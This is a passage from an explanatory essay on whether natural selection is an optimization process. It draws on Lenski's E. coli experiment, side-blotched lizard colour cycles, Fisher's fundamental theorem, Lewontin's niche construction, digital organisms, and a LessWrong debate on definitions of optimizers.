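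*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) calls this version sequential selection with memory, and proposes that a greater diversity of species gives a planet more ways to stabilize itself. If so, diversity corresponds to the correct letters in the lock. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Earth is the only living planet we know of, and its repeated survival could also be luck.

### Pando, and whether reproduction is necessary

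Pando is an aspen grove in Utah that covers about 40 hectares and is a single genetic individual. All its trunks grow from one root system, which is thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of years old. Individual trunks die, and new ones come up within 30 or 40 metres of older ones. Where the soil is good and few animals graze, trunks live longer, so new ones keep appearing nearby and that part of the grove gets denser. Arthur uses this to explain the grove's shape by cumulative selection. Trunks vary in position, some positions last longer than others, and the short distance between old and new trunks provides the memory. If new trunks came up anywhere in the 40 hectares, good soil would still keep its trunks alive for longer, but a dense patch would get no more new trunks than a sparse patch of the same size.

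Pando is a weak example of selection without reproduction, though. The philosopher François Papale points out that new trunks grow from old ones much as new bacteria come from old bacteria, so ordinary natural selection among trunks might explain the grove equally well. Arthur concedes that Pando alone is no reason to abandon the standard theory, and Bourrat counts this kind of growth as multiplication.

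Bourrat's own argument applies more directly to Gaia. When a bacterium acquires a useful mutation, its descendants spread, and the next useful mutation will probably occur in one of them. Among things that persist without reproducing, a useful change stays where it arose, and the next one will probably occur in something that lacks the first. Bourrat therefore considers it practically impossible for such things to develop anything as complex as an eye.

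The lock is a counterexample to this as a general claim, since it collects 23 improvements in a single object. But it does so only because it makes hundreds of attempts and survives them all. A collection of things that change rarely, and usually die when they change for the worse, would behave as Bourrat expects. Bourrat has suggested measuring such differences with the Price equation, a formula that separates change caused by selection from change with other causes, and published such an analysis of Gaia in 2023.

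In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, Zhang and Li (2025) defend the traditional view that complex adaptations require parents and offspring, though they don't discuss Gaia. They criticize a thought experiment by the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, in which a researcher makes bacteria that can't reproduce and exposes them to a poison. The researcher counts the survivors of each type, makes a new batch in the same proportions, and repeats this until the most resistant type has taken over. Charbonneau concluded that a population can evolve without any individual having a parent. Zhang and Li reply that the researcher, rather than the population, produces the change. They compare the bacteria to someone taking a swimming test while people underwater move her arms and legs.

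The same complaint applies to the lock, because whoever built it had to know the phrase to make the right wheels stop. Arthur answers that the lock is meant to test, in hindsight, whether small random changes could have produced a known, improbable result in a reasonable time, not to represent a process aiming at a phrase. That is a fair use of the model, but anyone applying it to a planet still has to find what corresponds to the stopping of the wheels.

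The disagreement is partly about words. Some animals pick up their gut microbes from their surroundings instead of from their parents. Zhang and Li deny that natural selection can build complex adaptations in such an animal and its microbes as a unit, because a mutation that kills the animal does little lasting harm to its microbes, which can move to another host. Arthur agrees that this isn't standard natural selection but calls it cumulative selection, since the average number of microbes per animal carries over from one generation to the next. Both the animals and the microbes in this example still reproduce. Zhang and Li think anyone who wants to drop reproduction from the theory should first find a convincing example in nature of a complex adaptation that arose without it. They found none among the cases Charbonneau and Papale had offered.

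## Bacteria in a flask: selection among those that all survive

A population can go through the same survival test many more times than a collection of rocks can, because its survivors replace the dead. Suppose that a population contains two types of organism. Each individual either dies young or survives to leave two offspring of its own type. The chance of surviving is 0.51 for one type and 0.50 for the other, and the types are otherwise equal. In each generation, the ratio of the better type to the worse grows by a factor of 0.51/0.50, or 1.02, so after t generations

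ratio = starting ratio × 1.02ᵗ

If the better type starts as one individual in a million, it makes up half the population after about 700 generations, because 1.02 to the power of 698 is about a million. After another 700 generations, only about one individual in a million belongs to the worse type.

Each individual in this example either passes or fails, but the test still ranks the two types because survival is partly a matter of luck. In nature, a slightly worse type usually has a slightly lower chance of passing. If instead every individual above a fixed standard lived and every individual below it died, two types that both met the standard would keep their proportions. Some computer programs that imitate evolution use a cut-off like this. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) calls it "very coarse" because it doesn't change the balance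 among the survivors.

One survival is weak evidence of which type an individual belongs to, because it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.02, or about 0.03 bits. An unbroken line of 700 survivors shifts them by about 20 bits, which is enough to bring a type that started at a frequency of one in a million to about even odds.

This only works if offspring inherit their parents' type. If they didn't, each generation would start again from the same mix, and the ratio would never get beyond 1.02 times its starting value. The population also has to be large enough. A single individual of the better type has a 49% chance of dying before it reproduces, and its first few descendants face the same risk, so its line dies out about 96% of the time. If there are 100 such individuals at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about 2%. So a type that starts as one in a million will probably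 disappear from a population of one million, but will probably take over a population of 100 million.

### Fast and slow zebras

Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, describes the same process with zebras. All the zebras in a herd run slowly until a fast one appears. Lions wander about until they find a herd, then pick a zebra at random and chase it. Its chance of being picked is the same whatever the mix of fast and slow zebras, and its chance of escaping depends only on its own speed. If fast zebras have fast offspring, they increase in every generation until the whole herd is fast. (When a type's fitness depends on the mix, as in the case of the side-blotched lizards, the outcome can be quite different.)

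The claim here is only that the fittest of the available types takes over. As Sober points out, nobody expects zebras to evolve machine guns. He gives three reasons why even the fittest available type can fail to take over. One is chance, which he illustrates with two coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. In ten tosses each, the 0.7 coin gets at least as many heads as the 0.9 coin about one time in five. In a thousand tosses each, this practically never happens.

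Sexual reproduction can also keep slow zebras in the herd. Suppose a zebra is fast only if it inherits different versions of a gene, A and a, from its two parents. Even if every zebra in the herd were fast, half of their offspring would inherit two copies of the same version and run more slowly. The last obstacle is time, since a biologist may observe the herd while the slow zebras are still dying out.

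### Selection as a gain in information

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, showed how to express the effect of selection as a gain in information. Let qᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i, and let wᵢ be that type's fitness. After selection, the type's share is

q′ᵢ = qᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness. Types that are fitter than average gain ground and the others lose it. Frank then takes the logarithm of each type's fitness and asks how much selection raises the population average, m̄. The answer is

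Δm̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) × log₂ (q′ᵢ / qᵢ) = D(q′‖q) + D(q‖q′)

The symbol Σ means adding up over all the types. For each type, the formula multiplies the change in its share by the number of times that share has doubled, which is negative if the share has shrunk. The two D terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(q′‖q) = Σ q′ᵢ × log₂ (q′ᵢ / qᵢ)

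A code designed for a population gives the shortest code words to its most common types. If we list the type of every individual in the new population using the old population's code, D(q′‖q) is the average number of extra bits per individual we need compared with using the new population's own code. D(q‖q′) is the average number of extra bits per individual when we list the old population using the new population's code. Their sum is the Jeffreys divergence.

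Suppose two types are equally common and one leaves twice as many descendants as the other. The fitter type's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The two divergences are about 0.082 and 0.085 bits, which add up to 1/6 of a bit. Average log fitness rises by the same amount, because the fitter type's share has grown by 1/6 and its log fitness is 1 bit higher than the other's.

Frank interprets this gain as information that the population acquires about its environment. The number of bits doesn't show what that information is about. To find out, we have to connect the change in shares to a trait, such as running speed.

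The formula gives zero when all types have the same fitness, however many individuals die. For example, a flood that drowns 99% of every type adds no information. This result expresses the complaint about ranking mathematically, but the complaint applies only if the types really do have the same fitness.

Adding up Frank's measure over successive generations doesn't give the total change selection has produced. When the better type in the earlier example rises from one in a million to half, the gains over the separate generations add up to 0.014 bits. If all 700 generations are treated as one step, the same change scores about 10 bits, because fitness then means the number of descendants after 700 generations. The measure also stays the same if selection reverses direction. An environment that favoured each type in alternate generations would produce a gain every time, although the population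 kept returning to its starting point. Similarly, Frank separates the effect of selection from the total change in a population because mutation and changes in the environment can undo what selection does. At equilibrium, the gains and losses are equal.

### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which shows selection acting on bacteria even though almost every newborn cell is viable. The experiment follows twelve populations of *E. coli*, which have now passed 80,000 generations.

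Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, explains the design. Six populations come from one ancestral strain and six from an almost identical strain, which differs by a genetic marker that doesn't affect fitness in the flasks. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, where the cells multiply about a hundredfold (between six and seven doublings) until the glucose runs out. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation.

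The daily transfer discards 99% of the cells at random, so it has the same effect as the flood. The types differ in how much they multiply before the next transfer. A cell that starts growing sooner or divides faster leaves more descendants in the flask, and so more in the 1% that is transferred.

Lenski's team also regularly freezes samples of living cells, so they can later thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its own descendants. They mix the two in one flask, let them grow, and count the colonies of each on a plate where the marker turns one kind red and the other white. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, meaning it doubled about 1.7 times for each doubling of the ancestor. If the two start in equal numbers, the descendants make up about 89% of the cells after one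 day.

*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that this method still involves a choice of scale. Suppose one mutant doubles 8 times in a day while the ordinary strain beside it doubles 6 times, and another mutant doubles 5 times while the ordinary strain beside it doubles 3.5 times. The first mutant has the bigger advantage per day, at 2 extra doublings against 1.5. The second has the bigger advantage per generation of the ordinary strain, at 43% against 33%. Fink and Manhart found that such choices can change the ranking of mutants in yeast and *E. coli*. But as long as the ordinary strain grows at all, both scales give the same answer about which of two competitors in a flask is becoming more common.

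Improvement has slowed since the early years, and the slowdown could mean that the bacteria are approaching a limit. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this in 2013 by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for generations, the curve with a limit was

w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

which never goes above about 1.70. The other was a power law, which has no limit:

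w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.095

Under the power law, each doubling of the elapsed time eventually raises fitness by about 7%. The power law fitted the data better, and it also predicted the later data better when the team used only the early data.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. (The other three no longer suited the test, for instance because their colonies were hard to count.) All nine got fitter between generations 40,000 and 50,000 and again by 60,000. The average gain over the whole period was 5.1%, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the curve with a limit.

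Fitness can't rise forever, since no cell can divide infinitely fast, but the power law predicts only a slow rise. By that formula, the bacteria would become twice as fit as the ancestor after about 286,000 generations, or some 118 years of daily transfers. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of inserting DNA into every gene. They found that the supply of beneficial mutations had shrunk over 50,000 generations, which is one reason for the slowdown, while the share of harmful ones had hardly changed.

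The ranking complaint fails here. Nearly all of a healthy bacterium's offspring survive, so survival scores almost nothing when they are the baseline, and nearly all of the improvement is in rank. The ranking also seems consistent. In hundreds of competitions between samples from one population, Lenski and a colleague found no significant sign of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

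### How alike the populations became

After 50,000 generations, typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Their mutations were also mostly in the same genes. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues (2016) sequenced 264 genomes from the twelve populations. In lineages with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the protein-coding genes. If these genes had simply contained spots that mutate unusually often, the populations would have shared identical mutations. They almost never did, which suggests that selection caused the pattern.

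Different mutations often had similar effects. John Favate and colleagues (2022) found that bacteria from different populations had remarkably similar levels of gene expression, although they shared few mutations. We would expect this if many variants can survive but selection still favors some of them over others.

Some of the similarities are side effects. Justin Meyer and colleagues (2010) tested six of the populations for resistance to a virus called lambda and found that most had become completely resistant, although the flasks contained no lambda. They inferred that a beneficial mutation, which turned down an unused metabolic pathway, also happened to block the virus. Someone who saw only the resistance might have concluded that it was a target of selection.

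The populations also differ in lasting ways. Six of them evolved unusually high mutation rates, which sped up their improvement slightly. Jessika Consuegra and colleagues (2021) describe another population, in which a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome became about eight times as common. Some of its early insertions were beneficial, but this population now has the lowest fitness of the twelve, perhaps because those insertions prevented later improvements. Selection favors the types that reproduce best at the time, even if their descendants have less potential to improve. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* reports a similar limit in yeast, where short-term fitness mostly, but not always, predicted which strains would win in the long run.

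The most striking difference appeared after about 31,000 generations, when one population began to eat citrate. The growth medium had contained citrate from the start, though not as food, and *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. No other population had evolved this ability by generation 66,000, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. The ability required a DNA rearrangement that put a gene for a transport protein next to a switch that was active in oxygen, and the cells needed other mutations to grow well on citrate. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted the population from its frozen samples, new citrate eaters arose only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve.

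How hard it is for bacteria to evolve citrate eating depends on their environment. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues at the University of Idaho obtained dozens of citrate-eating strains within weeks by giving *E. coli* little else to eat.

What selection favours changes somewhat even in a constant environment. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced whole populations every 500 generations and found that the genes under the strongest selection changed over time, partly because a mutation's value depends on earlier mutations. In most populations, they also found lineages that coexisted for long periods instead of one replacing the other. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* proposes that selection shifts between groups of genes with different functions until the groups improve at the same rate. The LTEE genomes fit this theory but test it only indirectly,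 because the theory is about how well each function works.

### What a shared criterion can explain

Brette objected that survival can't explain why humans speak and nematodes don't. Lenski's populations faced the same criterion, with the same ancestor and environment, and they turned out mostly alike. Under the same criterion, a different ancestor or environment can lead to a different outcome.

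How quickly bacteria become fitter depends heavily on their environment. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that *E. coli* short of nitrogen became 56% fitter in that environment within 1,000 generations. Lenski's populations, which were short of carbon, needed at least 20,000 generations for a similar gain.

The starting point matters too. Losos (2017), in *Natural Selection*, compares penguins with dolphins. Both descend from land animals and chase fast prey through the sea, but dolphins swim with their tails and penguins with their wings. Birds have no bony tail for selection to make into a powerful fin, while their wings were already good at pushing against air. Variation matters as well, since the other eleven populations had the same unused citrate but lacked the mutations needed to eat it.

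A criterion that all species share can therefore help explain why they differ, but only together with their starting points, variation and environments. Similarly, gravity pulls on both a feather and a bowling ball, so it can't by itself explain why the ball lands first. The explanation needs both gravity and air resistance.

The same reasoning applies to brains. Extra neurons take energy to run and time to grow. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefits of being cleverer for a nematode that matures in a few days, but not for an ape that lives for decades and learns from its companions. Selection could then favour a small nervous system in one lineage and a large one in the other by the same criterion. This is a hypothesis, and survival alone doesn't show that it is true. To test it, biologists would have to compare variants or closely related species, since they can't revive an ancestral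 ape and compare it directly with its descendants.

Much of Brette's complaint therefore still holds. "Optimized for survival" leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a human from a nematode. Blount, Lenski and the biologist Jonathan Losos concluded in a 2018 review that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but that lineages are more likely to evolve differently the longer they have been separate. The human and nematode lineages split more than 500 million years ago.

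Even in the flasks, a shared criterion and a shared starting point leave most of the genetic detail unexplained. Specifying one protein-altering mutation among all the possible ones in *E. coli* takes roughly 23 bits. Knowing from eleven populations which 2% of genes contain half of these mutations would save about 2 bits per mutation in describing the twelfth.

But Brette's claim that nematodes and humans are equally well adapted goes too far. Natural selection gives us no reason to call them equal, just as it gives us no reason to rank chickens against water fleas. It does give us a way to rank a bacterium against its own ancestor, and the local optimization that Brette allows for was still going on in Lenski's flasks after 60,000 generations.

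## Side-blotched lizards: selection with no fixed ranking

Lenski could rank his bacteria because a type that beat one rival generally beat the others too, but male side-blotched lizards have no such ranking. The males of this small species from western North America have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males look like females and hold no territory, so they sneak into other males' territories to mate.

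Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Orange males have more testosterone and stamina than blue males and can dominate them. But an orange male can't watch every female on a large territory, so yellow males can mate with some of them. Blue males stay close to their mates and so lose fewer matings to yellow males.

In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Sinervo and Lively put field measurements of the three strategies into a mathematical model. The model predicted that each colour would become common in turn, and over six years in the field, blue gave way to orange, orange to yellow, and yellow to blue. The cycle takes about five years, so the original data covered little more than one cycle, but later fieldwork also found it.

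Biologists call a type's fitness frequency-dependent if it changes with how common the various types are. In a toy version of the lizards' game, a male's fitness is 1 plus the share of the population that he beats, minus the share that beats him. If 60% of males are blue and the other colours have 20% each, orange males have a fitness of 1.4, blue males 1.0 and yellow males 0.6. If 60% are orange instead, the fitness of orange males drops to 1.0 and that of yellow males rises to 1.4, even though the lizards of each colour are the same as before.

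### Why the colours get no bits

Suppose we want to give each colour a fixed score, so that the score rises whenever one colour replaces another. The three replacements require:

orange > blue  
yellow > orange  
blue > yellow

Together these put blue above yellow, yellow above orange and orange above blue, so blue would have to score higher than itself. Without a consistent order, the formula for bits has nothing to count. Allowing ties doesn't help much, because if a replacement only has to avoid lowering the score, all three colours must score the same, and a lizard gets no bits for its colour.

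Yudkowsky doesn't count going round such a cycle as optimizing. In a passage that a reader quotes under *Optimization*, he wrote that "churning through preference cycles is stupid" unless the stages along the way are valuable in themselves. Another reader quotes him as saying that neither evolution nor humans have consistent preferences, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation.

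A third reader objected that going in circles can be sensible, since a prisoner offered food, water or a good book every few hours won't pick the same thing each time. That is true, but the prisoner gets hungry again whatever he picks, and each choice leaves him better off than no choice would. The lizards differ because selection itself brings the population back to where it started.

### Two versions of a gene

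Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two genetic versions behind the three colours, not the three versions of one gene that biologists had assumed for decades. They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and traced the colour difference to one stretch of DNA, next to a gene that helps make both pigments and chemicals that affect behaviour, such as adrenaline and dopamine. All the orange males had two copies of one version, O. All but three of the blue males had at least one copy of the other version, B, and so did most of the yellow males tested.

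Corl and colleagues think that a male with B turns blue if he wins a territory, and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks. Observers have seen yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory became free. In 14 years of field surveys, blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years, and orange males in the others, as we would expect if blue and yellow males share a version of the gene.

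At the level of genes, then, selection does not cycle through three types. O spreads when blue males are common, because orange males can dominate them. When orange males are common, B spreads, mainly through its yellow males. There is still no fixed ranking of O and B, because which one does better depends on which males are common.

The failure may be confined to a small part of the lizard, though. Corl and colleagues found no general difference between orange and blue males across the rest of the genome. Selection could therefore be consistently improving the lizards' eyes or livers while their throat colours cycle.

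### When the fitter type wins and fitness falls

Even when one type always does better than another, selection can leave the whole population worse off. In the previous section's zebra herd, a zebra's chance of being chased didn't depend on how fast the others ran. Sober also describes a herd in which fast zebras kick up more dust, and lions find herds by looking for dust clouds. The lions are lazy, so once they find a herd they prefer to chase the slow zebras. Fast zebras always do better than slow ones, but all of them do worse as fast zebras become more common.

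Suppose that in a slow herd, 80% of slow zebras and 90% of the occasional fast ones survive the year, while in a fast herd, 50% of slow zebras and 60% of fast ones do. As selection turns the slow herd into a fast one, its survival rate falls from 80% to 60%. Speed still counts as bits of optimization when measured by rank, because fast zebras survive at a higher rate than slow ones throughout. Sober concludes that optimality models don't depend on selection improving fitness.

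The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher constructed an example of such a decline, even though a theorem he had published earlier, in 1930, seems to rule it out. What he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection equates the rate at which a population's average fitness increases with its additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. Variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that average fitness can never fall.

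George Price proposed a solution in 1972. He interpreted Fisher's fundamental theorem as covering only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if selection changed how common each gene was but each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same.

The toy lizards show the difference, if we assume that sons have their father's colour. We start again with 60% blue, 20% orange and 20% yellow, so the average fitness is 1. After one generation, 60% of males are blue, 28% are orange and 12% are yellow. If each colour had kept its old fitness, the average would now be 1.064. This gain of 0.064 equals the initial variance in fitness, as the theorem requires. But each colour's fitness has changed with the mix, and the actual average is still exactly 1. It is always 1 in this model because whatever one male gains over another, the other loses.

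The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, compares this to selection pushing a population uphill with one hand while reshaping the landscape with the other. The population may end up higher, lower or at the same level. Some philosophers and biologists have defended the theorem as a statement about what selection does in a constant environment, where the environment includes the mix of genes. In a longer paper, *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch replies that this defence is empty whenever fitness depends on the mix of genes, because selection can't act without changing that mix.

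Average fitness can also fall when fitness doesn't depend on how common the types are. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran gave an example with two genes. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helps a parent may harm offspring that inherit it in a different combination.

### Fitness as something individuals maximize

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried a different approach, called Formal Darwinism. It concerns individuals instead of the population average, and aims to show that selection leads organisms to act as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. Grafen proved several links between the mathematics of gene frequencies and the mathematics economists use for rational choice. One is that if individuals differ in fitness, every gene becomes more or less common according to how it correlates with fitness.

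Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but denies that they show organisms getting closer to an optimum. The links also hold in a population that cycles, where each gene that spreads is better than its current rivals but the changes produce no cumulative improvement. He cites the lizards as an example. Grafen's results don't establish how common such cases are.

Populations that have stopped changing also pose a problem. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, and some children inherit the disease in every generation. This stable balance isn't a resting point in Grafen's sense, because many people lack the best available trait. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would be a resting point, although the next generation would not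 all have one copy, as with the herd of fast zebras with two different versions of a gene.

Birch suggests that biologists stop looking for a universal principle and look for conditional ones. They would ask which mating patterns, mutation rates and social conditions let selection produce the best available version of a trait, and then check whether a particular species met them. Conversely, if a trait is close to the best available, such conditions may well have held in the species' past, and biologists can look for evidence of them. This approach seems right because it explains why optimality models work well for some traits without implying that they will work for all.

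### Organisms help to make their own problems

Lewontin's argument is broader than the lizard example because it applies to the whole environment, not just to rivals. Biologists often describe adaptation as solving a problem that the environment sets. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, objected that this requires niches, or ways of life, to exist before there are organisms to fill them. Without organisms, there are endless ways to divide the world into niches. For example, many snakes live in grass, but none live by eating it.

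His later essay *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983) gives the example of thrushes that break snail shells against stones. The stones matter to these thrushes but not to a woodpecker in the tree above. Breaking shells became a problem only once thrushes ate snails. Organisms also change their surroundings physically. White pines in New England cast such deep shade that their own seedlings can't grow beneath them, so other trees replace them.

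The essay puts the argument into equations. Let O stand for the organism and E for its environment. In the traditional picture, the organism responds to an environment that changes by its own rules:

dO/dt = f(O, E)  
dE/dt = g(E)

Lewontin replaces the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E)

so that each now affects how the other changes. The ancestors of sea lions were land animals, and at first the water was probably only a marginal part of their lives. Each small improvement in swimming let them spend more time there, which made further improvements more valuable.

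This makes it hard to name the target in advance, but some body shapes still work better than others. Water slows a blunt animal chasing fish more than a streamlined one, whatever its ancestry. Lewontin concedes that if niches don't exist in advance, biologists need another explanation for why unrelated animals evolve similar forms. Physics seems to provide much of that explanation, because it often determines which solutions work for the problems created by an organism's way of life.

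The coupled equations also suggest why the flask experiment gave such a steady ranking. The bacteria use up their glucose and fill the flask with waste, but the daily move to fresh medium undoes most of that, and few wild populations have their environment reset so regularly.

Lewontin reports evidence that selection doesn't make lineages safer in the long run. Van Valen found that, within two classes of marine invertebrates, old genera were about as likely to go extinct as young ones. If selection steadily improved their fit to the environment, the old genera should have been less likely to die out. Van Valen's explanation was that the environment keeps getting worse for existing organisms, and selection mostly lets them keep up. He named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. This counts against the idea that a lineage's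 chance of survival rises over time, but a new variant can still be better than its ancestor in current conditions.

### Fowler and Byrnes on moving targets

The lizards also appear in Stephen Fowler's argument on LessWrong that evolution isn't an optimizer in the sense AI safety researchers use. Fowler used the definition from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Hubinger and colleagues counted evolution as optimization, but Fowler argued that it fails their definition because nothing in nature contains an explicit measure of fitness.

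Fowler's other objection, that evolution's target moves, implies that evolution can go round in loops. A ball rolling down a mountain loses height until it stops, but a ball in a theme park's "lazy river", where pumps push water round a level channel, keeps moving forward and returning to where it started. Fowler gave the lizards' throat colours as a real example of evolution looping like the second ball.

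Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that an objective doesn't have to be written down anywhere. He gave the example of a line of computer code that repeatedly replaces a number y with

y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

With a suitable starting guess, y approaches 1/√x. If x is 4, the target is 0.5, and a first guess of 0.4 leads to 0.472 and then 0.498. The code is minimizing an error that it never calculates. Byrnes guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had required an explicit objective to keep people from inventing one afterwards. He thought it would be enough if someone could work out the objective fairly easily from how the process operates, without running it to the end.

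Byrnes's example of a moving target was AlphaZero, described earlier, whose objective stays the same while good play changes. Training against itself happened to make the program very strong, but Byrnes thought the method didn't guarantee this. Some other AI training does get stuck in loops. In one method, a network makes fake images while a second network learns to spot them. The first network can settle on a single image until the second recognizes it, switch to another, and eventually return to the original image.

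Fowler conceded that AlphaZero's training should count as optimization and that similar training on a different game could cycle. Fowler still saw one difference, because AlphaZero's program contains the rules for checkmate, which a programmer could find and change, while an environment contains no such rules for fitness. But Fowler now thought the definition's requirement of an explicit objective needed adjusting.

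Byrnes is right that a changing opponent doesn't rule out optimization. But "always fitness" is a weaker answer than "always checkmate", because a lizard's fitness depends on the other lizards, while whether a position is checkmate doesn't depend on which other programs exist. A better test is to compare each new version with a fixed set of old ones. AlphaZero passes if its later versions generally beat its earlier ones, and Lenski's bacteria passed when his team thawed their ancestors for comparison. The lizards would fail, because an orange male would do well against old blue males and badly against old yellow ones, however many times the cycle had repeated.

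### Two ways to keep the word

One fix is to say that selection optimizes locally and temporarily. While 60% of the toy lizards are blue, the colours have a consistent fitness ranking, with orange first, blue second and yellow last. In that population, an orange male scores about 2.3 bits because only 20% of males are at least as fit. When 60% of males are orange, he scores only about 0.3 bits.

This works for as long as the ranking lasts, but cumulative selection needs a ranking that lasts for many steps. Yudkowsky remarked in the comments under *Optimization* that most things we usefully call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly. The ranking of throat colours lasts perhaps a year or two, which is barely enough time to check a prediction. If a ranking didn't have to last for some minimum time, the ball in the lazy river would also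 count as optimizing, one moment at a time.

The other repair is to make the coexistence of the three colours the target. This works only if populations return to a balanced mix, and in the toy model they don't. When the colours have equal shares, each has a fitness of 1 and the mix stays the same, but after any small disturbance the swings grow with each cycle. The balanced mix is therefore not a target by Flint's definition.

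In some forms of Corl and colleagues' model, which has two versions of the gene, the population settles into a stable mix. In another, it goes through a cycle of about six generations. They also ran simulations with random chance, using 100 lizards for up to 1,000 generations. The old model, with three versions, lost at least one version in 91% of runs, while the new one lost a version in only 3% of runs if 40% of the males with B became yellow.

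The target still has to be narrower than "both versions are present". Selection can't bring back a version that has disappeared, so the basin for that target is no larger than the target itself, as with the bottle cap. Suppose instead that O could start at any share of the population with equal probability and always ended up within a particular range 10 percentage points wide. That would be about 3.3 bits of optimization, attributed to the population's mix rather than to any one colour.

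Coexistence is also a different target from survival. Corl and colleagues report that side-blotched lizards have lost the three-colour system eight times, and UC Santa Cruz (2010) notes that populations with fewer colours can persist and even become new species. The European wall lizard, a different species, has three colours of its own. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller, 2026) describes how a newly evolved type upset a balance that had lasted about a million years. A mix that is stable against the types it already contains can still collapse when a better competitor appears.

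## Digital organisms and RNA: when the larger set of survivors wins

When copying errors are common, a type that copies itself slowly but has many working variants can outcompete a faster type that has few, because more of its faulty copies still work. In the experiments and models below, the number of acceptable outcomes therefore affects which outcome occurs, whereas so far it has affected only the score an outcome gets.

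### Survival of the flattest

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, in a simulated world with limited room. Programs that leave more copies crowd out the rest. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, review an experiment they published in 2001 with three colleagues, including Lenski. The team let two populations evolve from each of 40 ancestral programs for 1,000 generations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other but under otherwise identical conditions.

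In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of those pairs more than ten times as fast. The team then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The fast copier always won at low rates and always lost once the rate was high enough. In one pair, the slow copier began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copy. Mutations did less damage to the slow copiers, which occupied low plateaus of fitness instead of high, narrow peaks, so biologists call the effect "survival of the flattest".

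A simple model reproduces the switch. Assume that every mutation is either fatal or harmless. Then

growth = σ × e^(−αμ)

where σ is the number of copies a program makes per generation, μ is the average number of mutations per copy, and α is the share of mutations that are fatal. The second factor is the chance that a copy escapes all fatal mutations. Suppose the fast type makes 2 copies and 80% of its mutations are fatal, while the slow type makes 1.5 copies and only 20% of its mutations are fatal. At 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast type wins, with a growth of 1.85 against 1.47. The two are level at about 0.48 mutations per copy. At one mutation per copy, the slow type wins by 1.23 to 0.90. The fast type no longer even replaces itself, so it would die out without a competitor.

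The fittest type loses here only if fitness means copying speed. If fitness means the expected number of descendants over several generations, the slow type is fitter at high mutation rates, because a broken copy leaves no descendants. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) reach a similar view of a related effect in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, where a fast type loses its place to its own mutants. In their model, this happens when the mutants' disadvantage shrinks to zero, much as when a more robust species displaces a fragile one.

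Selection can favour more robust sequences even when all the sequences copy themselves equally fast. Suppose three working sequences, A, B and C, copy themselves at the same speed. One mutation turns A into B, another turns B into C, and both can happen in reverse. All other mutations are fatal. B has two working neighbours, while A and C have one each, so B's mutants survive more often. In a large population, the three end up in the proportions 1, √2 and 1, which makes B about 41% of the population and A and C about 29% each.

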